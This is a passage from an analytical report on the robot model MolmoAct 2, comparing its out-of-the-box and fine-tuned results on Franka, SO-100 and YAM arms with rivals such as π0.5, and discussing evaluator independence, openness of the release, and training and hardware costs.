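| Uncover a banana and put it on a plate | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
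| Total | 14 of 80 | 29 of 80 |

Chen, Jain and colleagues conclude that MolmoAct 2 is sensitive to the type of object. The first three tasks require the same basic movement, yet its successes ranged from eight to none. They also recorded how many of five steps the robot completed: reaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, moving it above the target and releasing it. MolmoAct 2 completed an average of 3.2 steps with the block but only 1.7 with the baseball, which is round and slippery, so it evidently reached the ball more often than it held on to it.

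Other failures had more to do with following the instruction. When the task involved two objects, the model moved one and then withdrew the arm, which fits its weak result on Ai2's bowl task. In the cluttered box, it picked up the wrong object and didn't go back for the right one. Told to close a drawer, it sometimes pressed on the top of the cabinet. MolmoAct 2 and π0.5 both closed things in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the simulated episodes, but both failed completely here, which suggests that those scores don't reliably predict performance on a real cabinet.

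It isn't certain which version of MolmoAct 2 the group used. They describe a model that reasons about depth before acting, which only the Think variant does, and Ai2's ready-to-run Think model is for LIBERO rather than DROID. If they used a model that Ai2 hadn't trained further for DROID, the results would understate what the DROID version can do. However, the eight successes with the banana make a complete mismatch unlikely.

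The group mainly wanted to test its own system, ARCHITECT, in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program for the robot. ARCHITECT succeeded in 65 of 80 trials, but only after a person had watched up to five attempts at each task and suggested corrections. MolmoAct 2 and π0.5 had no such help, so it is fairer to compare them with each other.

### Why do the Franka results disagree?

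The three groups' results on ordinary, single-object pick-and-place are as follows:

| Test | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, four tasks | 93% | 45% |
| Fang and colleagues, without the third position | 93% | 63% |
| Fan and colleagues, one task | 70% | 65% |
| Chen, Jain and colleagues, three tasks | 37% | 70% |

π0.5's results are fairly steady, at 63% to 70%, except at the third position in Ai2's test. MolmoAct 2's results range from 37% to 93% and account for most of the disagreement.

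The choice of objects probably explains much of this range. Ai2's four tasks included nothing as hard to grip as a baseball, and MolmoAct 2 did almost as well as π0.5 with the banana. The simulated results support this explanation, because MolmoAct 2's picking score fell more sharply than π0.5's when the objects and scenes became harder. But three objects are too few to establish which properties make an object difficult, and the block was an ordinary object that π0.5 placed every time.

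The wording of the instructions may also have affected the results. Chen, Jain and colleagues changed the instruction in every trial. In a separate test, π0.5 could put an apple on a pan when told to "grab" it but not when told to "move" it. They didn't repeat that test with MolmoAct 2. The DROID version of MolmoAct 2 finished its training on DROID's original instructions, so it may have lost some of the benefit of Ai2's more varied ones.

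The camera view, lighting and placement of the arm also differed between the laboratories, and each group used a single room or workspace. Separating these causes would require testing the same objects and instructions in several laboratories. For now, a new user of a Franka arm can reasonably expect MolmoAct 2 to complete some simple pick-and-place tasks immediately, but has little reason to expect the 93% that Ai2 measured.

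The real tests also reversed the simulation ranking of MolmoBot and MolmoAct 2. MolmoBot succeeded in 63% of the harder MolmoSpaces episodes, nearly three times MolmoAct 2's rate. On real Franka arms, MolmoBot succeeded in 40 of 80 pass-or-fail trials across tests by Ai2 and by Fan and colleagues, compared with 70 of 80 for MolmoAct 2. At least for these two models, training on real recordings seems to be a better sign of success on a real robot than a high simulator score.

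### The SO-100 hobby arm

The SO-100 test had five tasks with 15 trials each and used objects new to the models. Fang and colleagues compared MolmoAct 2 with SmolVLA, a small model from Hugging Face, and with π0, which Ai2 had trained on the same SO-100/101 dataset. The technical report's introduction states that both the DROID and SO-100/101 versions of MolmoAct 2 significantly outperform π0.5, but π0.5 wasn't part of this test.

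A trial earned 0.25 points if the arm reached the object, 0.5 if it picked it up and 1 if it finished the task. The percentages are therefore average scores and can be well above the share of completed tasks.

| Task | MolmoAct 2 | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork on a plate | 70.0% | 30.0% | 3.3% |
| Stack blocks | 20.0% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Tissues in a basket | 73.3% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Pen on a notebook | 86.7% | 80.0% | 3.3% |
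| Block in a box | 33.3% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 56.7% | 45.3% | 2.3% |

MolmoAct 2 won four of the five tasks but did very badly on the last. Its score of 33.3% means it put the block in the box at most 5 times in 15, whereas π0 must have done so at least 12 times. Without this task, the averages would be 62.5% for MolmoAct 2 and 34.2% for π0. Fang and colleagues don't explain the loss. MolmoAct 2 also had trouble with blocks in the stacking task and in the Franka test by Chen, Jain and colleagues, but those tests used different arms and versions of the model, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

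As with the Franka arm, the main text describes a randomly placed camera, but the appendix describes a fixed one, so the test probably covers only one camera position. This matters more for the SO-100 than for the Franka, because every owner sets up the arm and cameras differently.

*MolmoAct2 on our panel* (2026), a blog post from a small project that trains its own models for the arm, examines more set-ups but less directly. The project compared the model's predicted movement over the next second with what the human operator did, using 25,800 moments from 878 recorded datasets. As a baseline, it calculated the error of predicting that the arm would stay still.

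On datasets that Ai2 had used to train the SO-100/101 version, MolmoAct 2's error was about 10% smaller than the baseline's. On the others, it was about twice the baseline's. The project concludes that the model has memorised the rigs in its training data instead of learning to control an SO-100 in general. Its predicted movements were smooth and plausible but in the wrong part of the workspace.

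That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. An arm can complete a task by a different route from the operator's, so a large prediction error doesn't always mean failure, and standing still would never complete a task. The errors could also come from a calibration mismatch. Ai2's version expects an older joint calibration, so recordings from newer LeRobot software need converting first. The project ran Ai2's model without changes, and its description of the method mentions no conversion. If many of the unfamiliar datasets use the newer calibration and weren't converted, that alone could make the predicted positions wrong.

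Either explanation is a reason to be cautious with a new arm. An owner should check the calibration first, then watch a few slow trials. Ai2's own test shows that the model can work on at least one unfamiliar rig.

### The YAM arm and unfamiliar robots

Fan and colleagues ran a rare out-of-the-box test of the YAM version, using a pick-and-place task on an OpenYAM arm with a fine-tipped gripper that wasn't in its training data. They kept both arms switched on and used the usual cameras to match the model's expected inputs. It succeeded in 7 of 20 trials, and often failed when the object was farther away than the container or partly hidden behind it. OmniAct, which hadn't been trained on this arm either, succeeded in 13. The other models tested on the task never succeeded.

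The new gripper may have caused some of MolmoAct 2's failures, so 7 of 20 isn't a reliable measure of how well the model works on the standard rig. The task also needed only one arm, so the result provides little evidence of how well the model folds clothes or does the other two-handed tasks for which Ai2 collected its 720 hours of data.

The same group tested more drastic changes to the robot's body in simulation. Their benchmark has 2,000 episodes with computer-generated arms that differ in segment length and in the number, type and range of their joints. None of the models had trained on these bodies or scenes.

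| Model | All tasks | Pick up an object | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct 2, DROID version | 14.7% | 1.5% | 60.0% |
| MolmoAct 2, YAM version | 4.4% | 0.2% | 20.7% |
| π0.5, DROID version | 17.8% | 1.9% | 69.2% |
| OmniAct | 63.0% | 70.4% | 71.8% |

The DROID version of MolmoAct 2 picked up an object in 27.4% of the harder MolmoSpaces episodes with a Franka arm, but in almost none with an altered one. Most of its successes came from closing things, which needs less precision. The drop with the altered arm is to be expected, because the model produces a target angle for each joint, and the same angles put the gripper somewhere else if one segment of the arm is longer. MolmoAct 2 receives the robot's name and joint positions but no description of its shape, so it can't calculate the difference.

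OmniAct does receive a description of the joints and their positions relative to the cameras, but most of its advantage in simulation seems to come from the variety of its training data. Another model, trained on the same simulated demonstrations but without this description, still reached 57.9%. Fan and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on three of the six kinds of task. It succeeded in 41.1% of a small sample of episodes, compared with 8.0% for MolmoAct 2's DROID version on the same kinds of task.

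MolmoAct 2 can fail even with a familiar arm if the rest of the set-up is different. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on LIBERO-PRO, an extended version of the LIBERO benchmark, without training them on LIBERO first. MolmoAct 2, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 all scored 0%, both on the original tasks and on altered ones. In the paper's own system, a general-purpose VLM chooses short movements, such as forward by 12 millimetres, and ordinary control software carries them out. That system reached 66.7% on the original tasks.

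LIBERO's simulated Franka arm takes commands that specify how to move its hand, while DROID uses joint angles. The cameras and scenes also differ. Three separate models scored zero, which suggests a mismatch with the set-up rather than tasks that were too difficult. After training on LIBERO demonstrations, MolmoAct 2 reaches 97.2% on the standard benchmark.

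## How well does it work after fine-tuning?

Anyone with an unsupported robot has to fine-tune MolmoAct 2, and a laboratory with a supported one may still get better results by fine-tuning the model on recorded demonstrations of its own task. Fang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboEval, and on eight tasks with real YAM arms. It had the highest average score in all three evaluations, but only its lead on the real arms is too large to be explained by chance.

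### LIBERO

LIBERO uses a simulated Franka arm and four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the layout of the objects changes from task to task. In the Object suite, the arm moves a different object in each task. The Goal suite keeps the same scene and changes the instruction, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. Each suite comes with 500 demonstrations, or 50 per task. Ai2 trained one model on all four suites, which took about 1,150 GPU-hours.

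| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct 2 | 97.8% | 100.0% | 97.8% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.7% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| π0 | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 94.2% |
| First MolmoAct | 87.0% | 95.4% | 87.6% | 77.2% | 86.6% |

MolmoAct 2 clearly improves on the first MolmoAct, by more than ten points, but its leads over GR00T and π0.5 could be due to chance. MolmoAct 2 failed 56 times in 2,000 trials. Over the same number of trials, GR00T's score would mean about 60 failures and π0.5's about 63. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about one percentage point, five times MolmoAct 2's lead over GR00T. Confirming a lead of 0.2 points would take more than 50,000 trials per model.

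MolmoAct 2's lead also depends on its perfect score on the Object suite. On the other three suites it averages 96.3%, behind π0.5 at 96.4% and GR00T at 96.9%.

Ordinary training choices can change the score by more than these gaps. Hugging Face's further training, for example, raised it to 98.25%. LIBERO can therefore no longer rank strong models, though it can still identify a weak one.

A model could also get a high score on LIBERO without learning how to find and grasp an object such as a bowl. The test trials use the same tasks and objects as the demonstrations, in nearly the same positions, so the model could instead learn roughly where the arm went in the recordings.

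### When LIBERO's objects move

The extended benchmark LIBERO-Pro helps to separate these explanations by changing the scenes after training. Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, ran Ai2's released LIBERO model on it, with 400 trials for each kind of change:

| Condition | What changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | nothing | 97.2% |
| Semantic | the wording of the instruction | 97.2% |
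| Object | the appearance of the objects | 83.5% |
| Environment | the surroundings | 74.0% |
| Position | where the objects start | 23.0% |

An outside group reproduced Ai2's headline score exactly in the clean test. But the same model fails more than three-quarters of the time when the objects start in different positions.

The 97.2% average with reworded instructions is encouraging, because the model must have used the instructions to reach it. In many LIBERO tasks, a model could ignore the instruction and work out the task from the scene, but not in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene. Even if the model had scored 100% on the other three suites, it would have needed about 89% on Goal to reach that average.

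The failures with moved objects probably come from the fine-tuning data. LIBERO's demonstrations cover a small range of positions for each task, so the model can reproduce them well without learning to reach anywhere else. The model's earlier training included DROID recordings from many places, but tens of thousands of steps on LIBERO may have weakened what it learned from them. Testing a less fine-tuned version on the moved objects would show whether this happened.

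Kim and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, mainly tested a way to improve a trained model without changing its weights. They first train a critic, a network that estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success. A second, smaller network then learns to adjust each flow-matching step slightly toward movements the critic rates highly. On LIBERO-Pro, this raised the average over all five conditions from 75.0% to 76.2%, and the score with moved objects from 23.0% to 25.8%. These small adjustments can improve a movement that is nearly right, but they can't do much when the arm is heading to the wrong place.

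The LIBERO-Pro test didn't include π0.5 or GR00T, so it doesn't show whether MolmoAct 2 is unusually sensitive to object position. For someone recording demonstrations, the practical lesson is to move the objects between recordings.

### RoboEval

RoboEval has eight tasks for two simulated Franka arms, including passing a cube from one to the other, lifting a pot and packing a box. Fang and colleagues trained a single model on all eight tasks for 10,000 steps. Scores are far below 100%, which leaves more room to tell models apart than on LIBERO.

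| Task | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate a valve | 72% | 72% |
| Pack a box | 62% | 54% |
| Stack two blocks | 52% | 40% |
| Lift a tray | 46% | 32% |
| Hand over a cube | 36% | 40% |
| Lift a pot | 32% | 52% |
| Pick up a book | 30% | 22% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 18% | 12% |

Ai2 reports averages of 0.443 for MolmoAct 2 and 0.405 for π0.5. The eight task scores for MolmoAct 2 average 0.435, and Fang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Either way, the lead is too small to be convincing. Each task score has a margin of about ±14 points, which fits 50 trials per task. That would mean MolmoAct 2 succeeded in 174 of 400 trials and π0.5 in 162, and the 95% range for the difference is about −4 to 10 points.

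Both models were much better than the other three. An older version of GR00T, N1.5, succeeded in only 5 of 400 trials.

RoboEval also records how the arms move, and it includes figures from human operators who controlled the same simulated robot. These are the averages over the eight tasks:

| | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance the hands travelled | 2.0 m | 2.6 m | 0.7 m |
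| Duration in simulation steps | 584 | 571 | 117 |
| Average jerk | 17 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ | 28 m/s³ |
| Collisions with surroundings | 2.3 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Collisions of the robot with itself | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.04 |

With MolmoAct 2, the robot's hands travelled about a quarter less than with π0.5, and the robot hit itself less than half as often. These differences are more noticeable than the one in success rates, and they could matter on real hardware, where every collision risks damage. But MolmoAct 2 wasn't faster overall, taking less time than π0.5 on four tasks and more on the other four.

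The human operators did the same jobs with about a third of the movement and in a fifth of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human figures cover only successful demonstrations, while the models' figures include failed attempts that may have run until time was up. The human figures for the two book tasks show no variation, so they probably come from one demonstration each.

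Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and Fang and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of smooth, stable motion. But halving a movement's speed also divides its jerk by eight. The human operators had the highest jerk in the table, almost certainly because they worked much faster. MolmoAct 2's low figure may therefore partly reflect its slowness.

The technical report uses the wrong numbers for one of its efficiency claims. Fang and colleagues write that MolmoAct 2's joints travelled about half as far as π0.5's when stacking two blocks (1.04 versus 2.16), but those are the numbers of collisions with the surroundings. The path lengths were 6.16 radians for MolmoAct 2 and 10.44 for π0.5, a reduction of about 41%.

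In the tray task, MolmoAct 2 completed an average of 91% of the steps but succeeded in only 46% of trials, so it often failed near the end.

### Eight tasks on real arms

The largest real-world test compared five models on eight tasks, with 50 trials per model and task. MolmoAct 2's rivals included OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA with a fine-tuning method designed for speed and accuracy; Cosmos Policy, a video-generating model adapted to control robots; and X-VLA, a VLA designed for many kinds of robot.

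The tasks took place in a laboratory and in settings such as a kitchen, a pantry and a wet laboratory. Some tasks used a YAM rig on a mobile base.

| Task | MolmoAct 2 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store cups | 100.0% | 96.0% | 85.9% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Store test tubes | 67.0% | 42.0% | 17.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Make popcorn | 64.0% | 24.4% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 5.2% |
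| Stack cups | 54.0% | 60.5% | 62.0% | 64.5% | 5.5% |
| Store candy | 40.5% | 26.5% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Prepare a pipette | 33.0% | 28.5% | 27.5% | 32.0% | 11.5% |
| Store toys | 32.0% | 2.0% | 26.0% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
| Hang tools | 14.0% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Average | 50.6% | 35.5% | 32.2% | 15.5% | 4.9% |

(The results list one task as "Linearbot". By elimination, it is the popcorn task.)

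Fang and colleagues call these success rates, but 50 pass-or-fail trials can't produce a figure like 40.5%. The graders presumably gave partial credit, so the share of completed tasks may be lower. In its announcement, Ai2 more accurately calls the 0.51 figure an average score.

With 400 trials per model, the margin of error on the difference between two models' averages is at most about seven points, so MolmoAct 2's 15-point lead over OpenVLA-OFT is too large to come from luck in the trials. But about four-fifths of that lead comes from three of the eight tasks: making popcorn, storing toys and storing test tubes. Its lead over π0.5 comes mostly from popcorn and test tubes. On the other six tasks, MolmoAct 2 averages 46% and π0.5 averages 38%.

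Ai2 emphasises that MolmoAct 2 came first in seven of the eight tasks. In preparing a pipette, it beat Cosmos Policy by only one point, effectively a tie. Three models did better at stacking cups, but that could also be chance, since a ten-point gap is within the margin of error for 50 trials.

For a user, the spread between tasks matters more than the ranking. The model put cups away every time but scored only 14% at hanging tools on a pegboard. The two wet-laboratory tasks fall in between. If the 67% for test tubes consisted entirely of complete successes and each attempt was independent, a robot handling ten tubes would get all of them right only about 2% of the time. Ai2 wants robots to do this kind of work for hours on end, which would require much higher scores.

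### What shaped the result

Ai2 trained a separate copy of MolmoAct 2 for each of the eight tasks, so no copy had to tell instructions apart or keep one skill while learning another. The scores therefore don't show how well a single model would do all eight. On LIBERO and RoboEval, Ai2 did test a single model on multiple tasks.

Each task also used the same three object layouts in the trials as in the demonstrations. The LIBERO-Pro results show how much familiar layouts can matter. This restriction could be acceptable in a café that always keeps its cups on the same shelf, but not in most homes.

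MolmoAct 2 also started with far more training data from the robot. Its base model had already learned from Ai2's 720 hours of YAM recordings how the arms respond to commands and what the scene looks like through their cameras. The other models had to learn this from the demonstrations of each task.

That experience helps anyone who owns two YAM arms, because the downloaded model already has it. But it also makes it hard to tell from the test whether MolmoAct 2's design is better than π0.5's. Ai2 could have compared the designs more fairly by training π0.5 on the same 720 hours first, or by testing both models on an arm that neither had been trained on.

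π0.5 may have had a further handicap. Fang and colleagues describe the version they used on the YAM arms as π0.5-DROID, which had already specialised in controlling a single Franka arm. If they fine-tuned that version, π0.5 had to adapt from one arm to two, while MolmoAct 2 started from a general base that already knew the rig. The general version of π0.5 would have been a fairer starting point.

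### Who ran the test

Cortex AI set up and ran the trials. Ai2 hired it for what the announcement calls a "third-party benchmark", meant to check the model outside Ai2's own laboratory. But Cortex AI had also helped collect the 720 hours of YAM data, and the technical report lists the company as an author affiliation. It therefore had an interest in the data proving useful, though that doesn't mean it graded unfairly.

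Ai2 says it gave all five models the same training protocol and trained each until it stopped improving. It also published the recordings of its evaluations, so anyone can watch the attempts and check the grading.

The recordings are the stronger safeguard because they can expose a biased grader, but they can't make up for MolmoAct 2's head start on the YAM rig. Using an identical protocol can also be unfair, since the same settings may not suit every model. Cosmos Policy had the best score for stacking cups but scored zero for storing them on a shelf, where three other models scored at least 86%. A problem with its training or set-up seems more likely than a complete inability to do the task.

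### New positions, lighting and wording

Fang and colleagues also changed the conditions for four of the tasks: stacking cups, storing test tubes, storing candy and preparing a pipette. They moved the objects to places outside the training data, changed the lighting, rephrased the instruction or added unfamiliar objects as distractors. They describe giving each model 20 trials for each change, five per task.

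The first row of this table gives the models' average scores on the same four tasks in the main test, for comparison:

| Condition | MolmoAct 2 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (main test) | 48.6% | 39.4% | 33.1% |
| Lighting | 62.1% | 46.3% | 33.7% |
| Rephrased instruction | 60.4% | 51.3% | 26.2% |
| Distractors | 54.1% | 48.3% | 33.2% |
| Moved objects | 26.3% | 13.8% | 15.0% |
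| Average of the four changes | 50.7% | 39.9% | 27.0% |

MolmoAct 2 scored higher with the changes than without them, except when the objects moved. Dimmer light or an extra object on the table is unlikely to make a task easier, so the increases are probably noise from the small number of trials. The model may also have differed between the tests, because Fang and colleagues list it as MolmoAct2-Think in this test. Still, there is no sign that lighting, wording or distractors lowered its scores much.

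The rephrasing result is less informative than the others. Each copy of the model had learned only one task, so it could have ignored the instruction and still done the right task.

Moving the objects cut MolmoAct 2's score nearly in half and had an even larger effect on OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Twenty trials are too few for a precise figure, but all three models' scores fell sharply, as MolmoAct 2's did on LIBERO-Pro. The overall average of 50.7% obscures this weakness because it gives position the same weight as three changes that barely affected the model, even though objects in an ordinary kitchen move far more often than the lights fail.

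MolmoAct 2 scored highest under all four changes. With about 80 trials per model, its overall 11-point lead over OpenVLA-OFT could be due to chance, but its 24-point lead over π0.5 is less likely to be.

### Fine-tuning by another laboratory

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned MolmoAct 2 for a real YAM arm, which gives a better idea of what an outside laboratory can expect. They started from the two-arm YAM version but used only the right arm. They recorded about two and a half hours of demonstrations, 424 across four tasks, and trained for up to 20,000 steps on one Nvidia B200 processor.

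The model put a ball on a plate in 39 of 50 trials. The starting positions of the ball and plate varied between trials. In a longer task, the robot opened a box, put the ball inside and closed the box in 11 of 25 trials.

MolmoAct 2 opened the box in 15 trials, put the ball inside in 12 and closed the box in 17, so it closed the box at least five times without the ball in it. The model is not trained to check that one step worked before starting the next.

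Adding the critic-based guidance raised the results to 44 of 50 and 19 of 25. Kim and colleagues ran both versions from the same starting positions, and a paired test shows that chance alone would produce such a difference less than 1 time in 100. On LIBERO-Pro, the same method had gained only about one point. The gain may have been larger here because the real-robot model often came close to success, for example by dropping the ball on the way to the plate, so a small correction could make the attempt succeed.

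The guidance needs data beyond demonstrations. Kim and colleagues first had to run the fine-tuned model on the robot, record which attempts succeeded and train a separate critic for each task. This may be a good way for a laboratory to use robot failures it already logs.

### The Robocurve trials

Neither MolmoAct 2 nor π0.5 was the overall winner in an October 2026 comparison on two YAM arms. Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots, ran 20 trials of each model on each of five tasks. Verma, Cilio and colleagues at Kaedim, a company that makes 3D models, report the results in *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026).

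Robocurve gave points for partial progress. As percentages of the maximum, the scores are:

| Task | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a latte cup onto a board | 59.0% | 36.5% | MolmoAct 2 |
| Stack two blocks | 11.7% | 20.0% | π0.5 |
| Stack bowls | 59.5% | 58.5% | none |
| Put two bottles in a bin | 47.5% | 50.3% | none |
| Clear a table into a bin | 64.8% | 68.3% | none |
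| Average | 48.5% | 46.7% | none |

To judge which leads were clear, Verma and colleagues repeatedly resampled the trials and counted how often each model came out ahead. MolmoAct 2 led on the latte cup in 98% of the samples, and π0.5 led on the blocks in about 96%. The other three tasks were close to even.

MolmoAct 2 scored nothing in 13 of the 20 block trials. Judging by its scores, it lifted the red block in the other seven but never carried it over the blue one. The model also did badly with blocks on the SO-100 and in one of the outside Franka tests, so anyone working with small, plain objects should test the model on them before relying on it. It did stack two simulated blocks in 52% of its RoboEval trials, so the weakness isn't universal.

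Kaedim paid for Robocurve's trials, specified three of the five tasks and agreed on the choice of models. It wanted to show that its simulated scenes predict real results well, and it has no obvious stake in which model wins. Robocurve kept control of the method and scoring. That makes these trials more independent of Ai2 than the Cortex AI test was.

The trials are also harder to interpret because Verma and colleagues don't say whether either model had trained on demonstrations of these tasks. If MolmoAct 2 hadn't, the trials are an out-of-the-box test of its YAM version, and an average of 48.5% would be a good result. If both models had, π0.5 can match MolmoAct 2 after suitable training, even on the YAM robot that this version of MolmoAct 2 was built for. The camera heights also differed, at 88 centimetres above the table for MolmoAct 2 and 72 for π0.5, presumably to suit each model.

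MolmoAct 2 scored 50.6% in the Cortex AI test and 48.5% in the Robocurve test, while π0.5 scored 32.2% and 46.7%. The tasks and scoring differ, so the averages aren't directly comparable, but the way each group prepared π0.5 is a plausible reason the gap nearly disappears in the Robocurve test. Running the outside developers' YAM-trained version of π0.5 on the eight Cortex AI tasks, with the same demonstrations for both models, would show how much of MolmoAct 2's lead came from its experience with the rig.

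## How open is it, and who can use it?

Outsiders can download nearly everything Ai2 made for MolmoAct 2, including the model weights and the recordings of its tests. Repeating the robot training would take 64 data-centre processors about eight days, but running the model requires only one good graphics card and a supported robot.

### What Ai2 released

The release came in two parts, 23 days apart:

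| Date (2026) | Item | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Model weights | run, test and adapt the model |
| 5 May | Two-arm YAM recordings | train other models for the same rig |
| 5 May | Action tokenizer | turn movements into the model's action tokens |
| 5 May | Reference design for the two-arm rig | build the hardware |
| 28 May | Training and fine-tuning code | repeat or change the training |
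| 28 May | All other training data | see what the model learned from |
| 28 May | Recordings of Ai2's tests | check the grading |
| 28 May | Training recipe for the tokenizer | rebuild the tokenizer |

The AI Economy reported at launch that all the training code was already available, and the technical report's abstract also lists it as released. But Ai2's 5 May announcement described the code as "coming soon".

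The intended licence for the models is Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell software as long as they keep the legal notices. The LIBERO version's page didn't show a licence at first. In *Declare Apache-2.0 license*, hqfang proposed adding it and noted that Molmo2-ER and the LeRobot copy of the LIBERO model already declared Apache 2.0. A company should still check the page for the exact version it plans to use.

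A licence on the weights doesn't cover the recordings. Hundreds of people contributed to the SO-100/101 set, and anyone who wants to republish their recordings needs to check the original terms.

Fang and colleagues call the model "fully open in every respect". That is fair for Ai2's own work, but the components it started from are less open. The language model began as Alibaba's Qwen3 and the image encoder as Google's SigLIP 2. Both companies published the weights but not the original training data, so nobody outside them can repeat the initial training or check what data it used. These two parts hold about 87% of MolmoAct 2's parameters, though Ai2 has since trained them much further. Ai2 has its own language model with public training data, Olmo, which it used in one of the two versions of the first MolmoAct.

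### Comparison with other robot models

Fang and colleagues describe the leading robot models as closed, with private weights, data and training recipes, and say that the few exceptions release only weights. This is a little harsh on π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T, whose developers also publish code for running and fine-tuning them. The main differences around the time of MolmoAct 2's release were:

| | MolmoAct 2 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Gemini Robotics |
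|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | public | public | public | private |
| Robot training data | public | mostly private | partly public | private |
| Code | all stages of robot training | running and fine-tuning | running and fine-tuning | private |
| Recipe | detailed report and scripts | outlined in papers | outlined in papers | outlined in papers |

Google sells access to Gemini Robotics-ER, the companion model that answers questions about a scene. Ai2 could include it in the spatial benchmarks, but only by sending questions to Google's servers.

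MolmoAct 2 and π0.5 are about equally open to a laboratory that only wants to adapt a model to its own robot. Ai2 fine-tuned π0.5 for its own comparisons. MolmoAct 2 is more open to people who want to study why a model behaves as it does. For example, π0.5 is better at opening drawers and doors, but outsiders can't check whether its private recordings are the reason. They can search MolmoAct 2's training data for drawers, or add some examples and train the model again.

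### The cost of rebuilding it

Fang and colleagues give the computing time for each stage of robot training, measured in hours on one H100. Dividing by the number of processors gives the length of each run:

| Stage | Processors | GPU-hours | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on action tokens | 64 | 5,760 | 90 hours |
| Post-training with the action expert | 64 | 2,304 | 36 hours |
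| Two-arm YAM version | 64 | 2,304 | 36 hours |
| DROID version | 32 | 1,152 | 36 hours |
| SO-100/101 version | 32 | 1,152 | 36 hours |
| Total | | 12,672 | |

(The technical report gives the DROID figure as "1.152 GPU hours". That would be about two minutes on 32 processors, so the decimal point is almost certainly a misprint for a comma.)

If the last two runs were done in parallel, 64 H100s would finish training in 198 hours. That would cost about $38,000 if each H100 rents for $3 an hour. A university group could plausibly raise that much, and someone who needs only one of the three robot versions could skip training the other two. Pre-training took roughly 40% less computing than it did for the first MolmoAct.

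The total leaves out Molmo2-ER, because Fang and colleagues report its training steps but not its hours. Its first stage processed at most 5.4 billion tokens. At the speed of the later pre-training, that would take about 290 GPU-hours, and the short rehearsal stage would probably add fewer than 100. Teaching the backbone about space therefore took little computing compared with teaching it to move. Training Molmo 2 and Qwen3 took far more, but anyone rebuilding the model can download both.

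MolmoAct2-Think needs its own post-training, with the same number of steps and processors as the standard model, so it would add at least about 2,300 GPU-hours. Each of the two LIBERO versions would add as many as 1,152 more. That last figure looks high, because Fang and colleagues list the same hours for the LIBERO and DROID runs, although the LIBERO run had half as many steps on the same number of processors. The numbers are probably rough estimates, and they cover only the final runs. A team that changes the recipe should expect to use more GPU-hours on some failed runs.

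Public data saves people who want to rebuild the model more work than public code does. Anyone can now download the 720 hours of demonstrations. Recording that much in two months would require about 80 hours of usable recording a week, plus time to reset the table between attempts.

In their retraining study, Hancock and colleagues came close to rebuilding MolmoAct 2 independently. They couldn't do the same for π0.5 because most of its original training data is private.

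### The cost of using it

Ai2's two-arm rig costs less than $6,000, and every part is on general sale. It consists of two YAM arms, an overhead Intel RealSense D435 camera, two smaller D405 cameras for close-up views, an adjustable mount and a table. The parts list doesn't include a computer, so one with a suitable graphics card would be an extra cost. I2RT Robotics, which makes the YAM arms, donated some of the arms Ai2 used in its tests. Ai2 says the company had no part in designing the tests or reporting the results.

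An SO-100 arm typically costs a few hundred dollars in parts, while a Franka arm costs tens of thousands. But in Ai2's out-of-the-box tests, MolmoAct 2 did much better on the Franka than on the SO-100.

How much graphics memory the model needs depends on what the owner wants to do. Hugging Face's LeRobot software normally stores the backbone in 16-bit numbers and the action expert in 32-bit ones. The parameter counts then give these estimates:

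| Use | Memory before working space |
|---|---|
| Running the model, normal setting | 11 GB |
| Running the model, all in 32-bit | 20 GB |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 19 GB |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 54 GB |

Training needs more memory because the software also stores a gradient and other running values for every parameter it adjusts. Full fine-tuning takes ten bytes for each of the backbone's 4.4 billion parameters and 16 for each of the action expert's 621 million, or about 54 GB in total. Hugging Face measured a peak of 55.15 GiB (about 59 GB) in a training test on one processor, which fits the estimate once images and intermediate results are added.

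A 16 GB graphics card should be enough to run the model. Fine-tuning with LoRA would be a tight fit on a 24 GB card, and full fine-tuning needs a data-centre processor. Hugging Face recommends LoRA for datasets with fewer than 200 demonstrations and says it usually matches or beats full fine-tuning at that size. It also calls freezing the backbone a practical choice, but this more than doubled the failure rate in Ai2's own LIBERO results.

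For each of its eight real YAM tasks, Ai2 fine-tuned the base model for 50,000 steps on eight H100s. At the pace of the DROID run, that would take about 18 hours, or 144 GPU-hours per task. At the same $3 per GPU-hour, the computing for one new task would cost around $430, though recording the demonstrations would be more work for most laboratories than the fine-tuning.

The LeRobot software has included MolmoAct 2 since 28 May. Robot owners can use it to record demonstrations, train the model and run it on a robot. Hugging Face offers converted copies for the three supported set-ups and LIBERO. The model requires an Nvidia card, and users have to match each camera to the name the model expects, because a camera connected under the wrong name would give it the wrong view.

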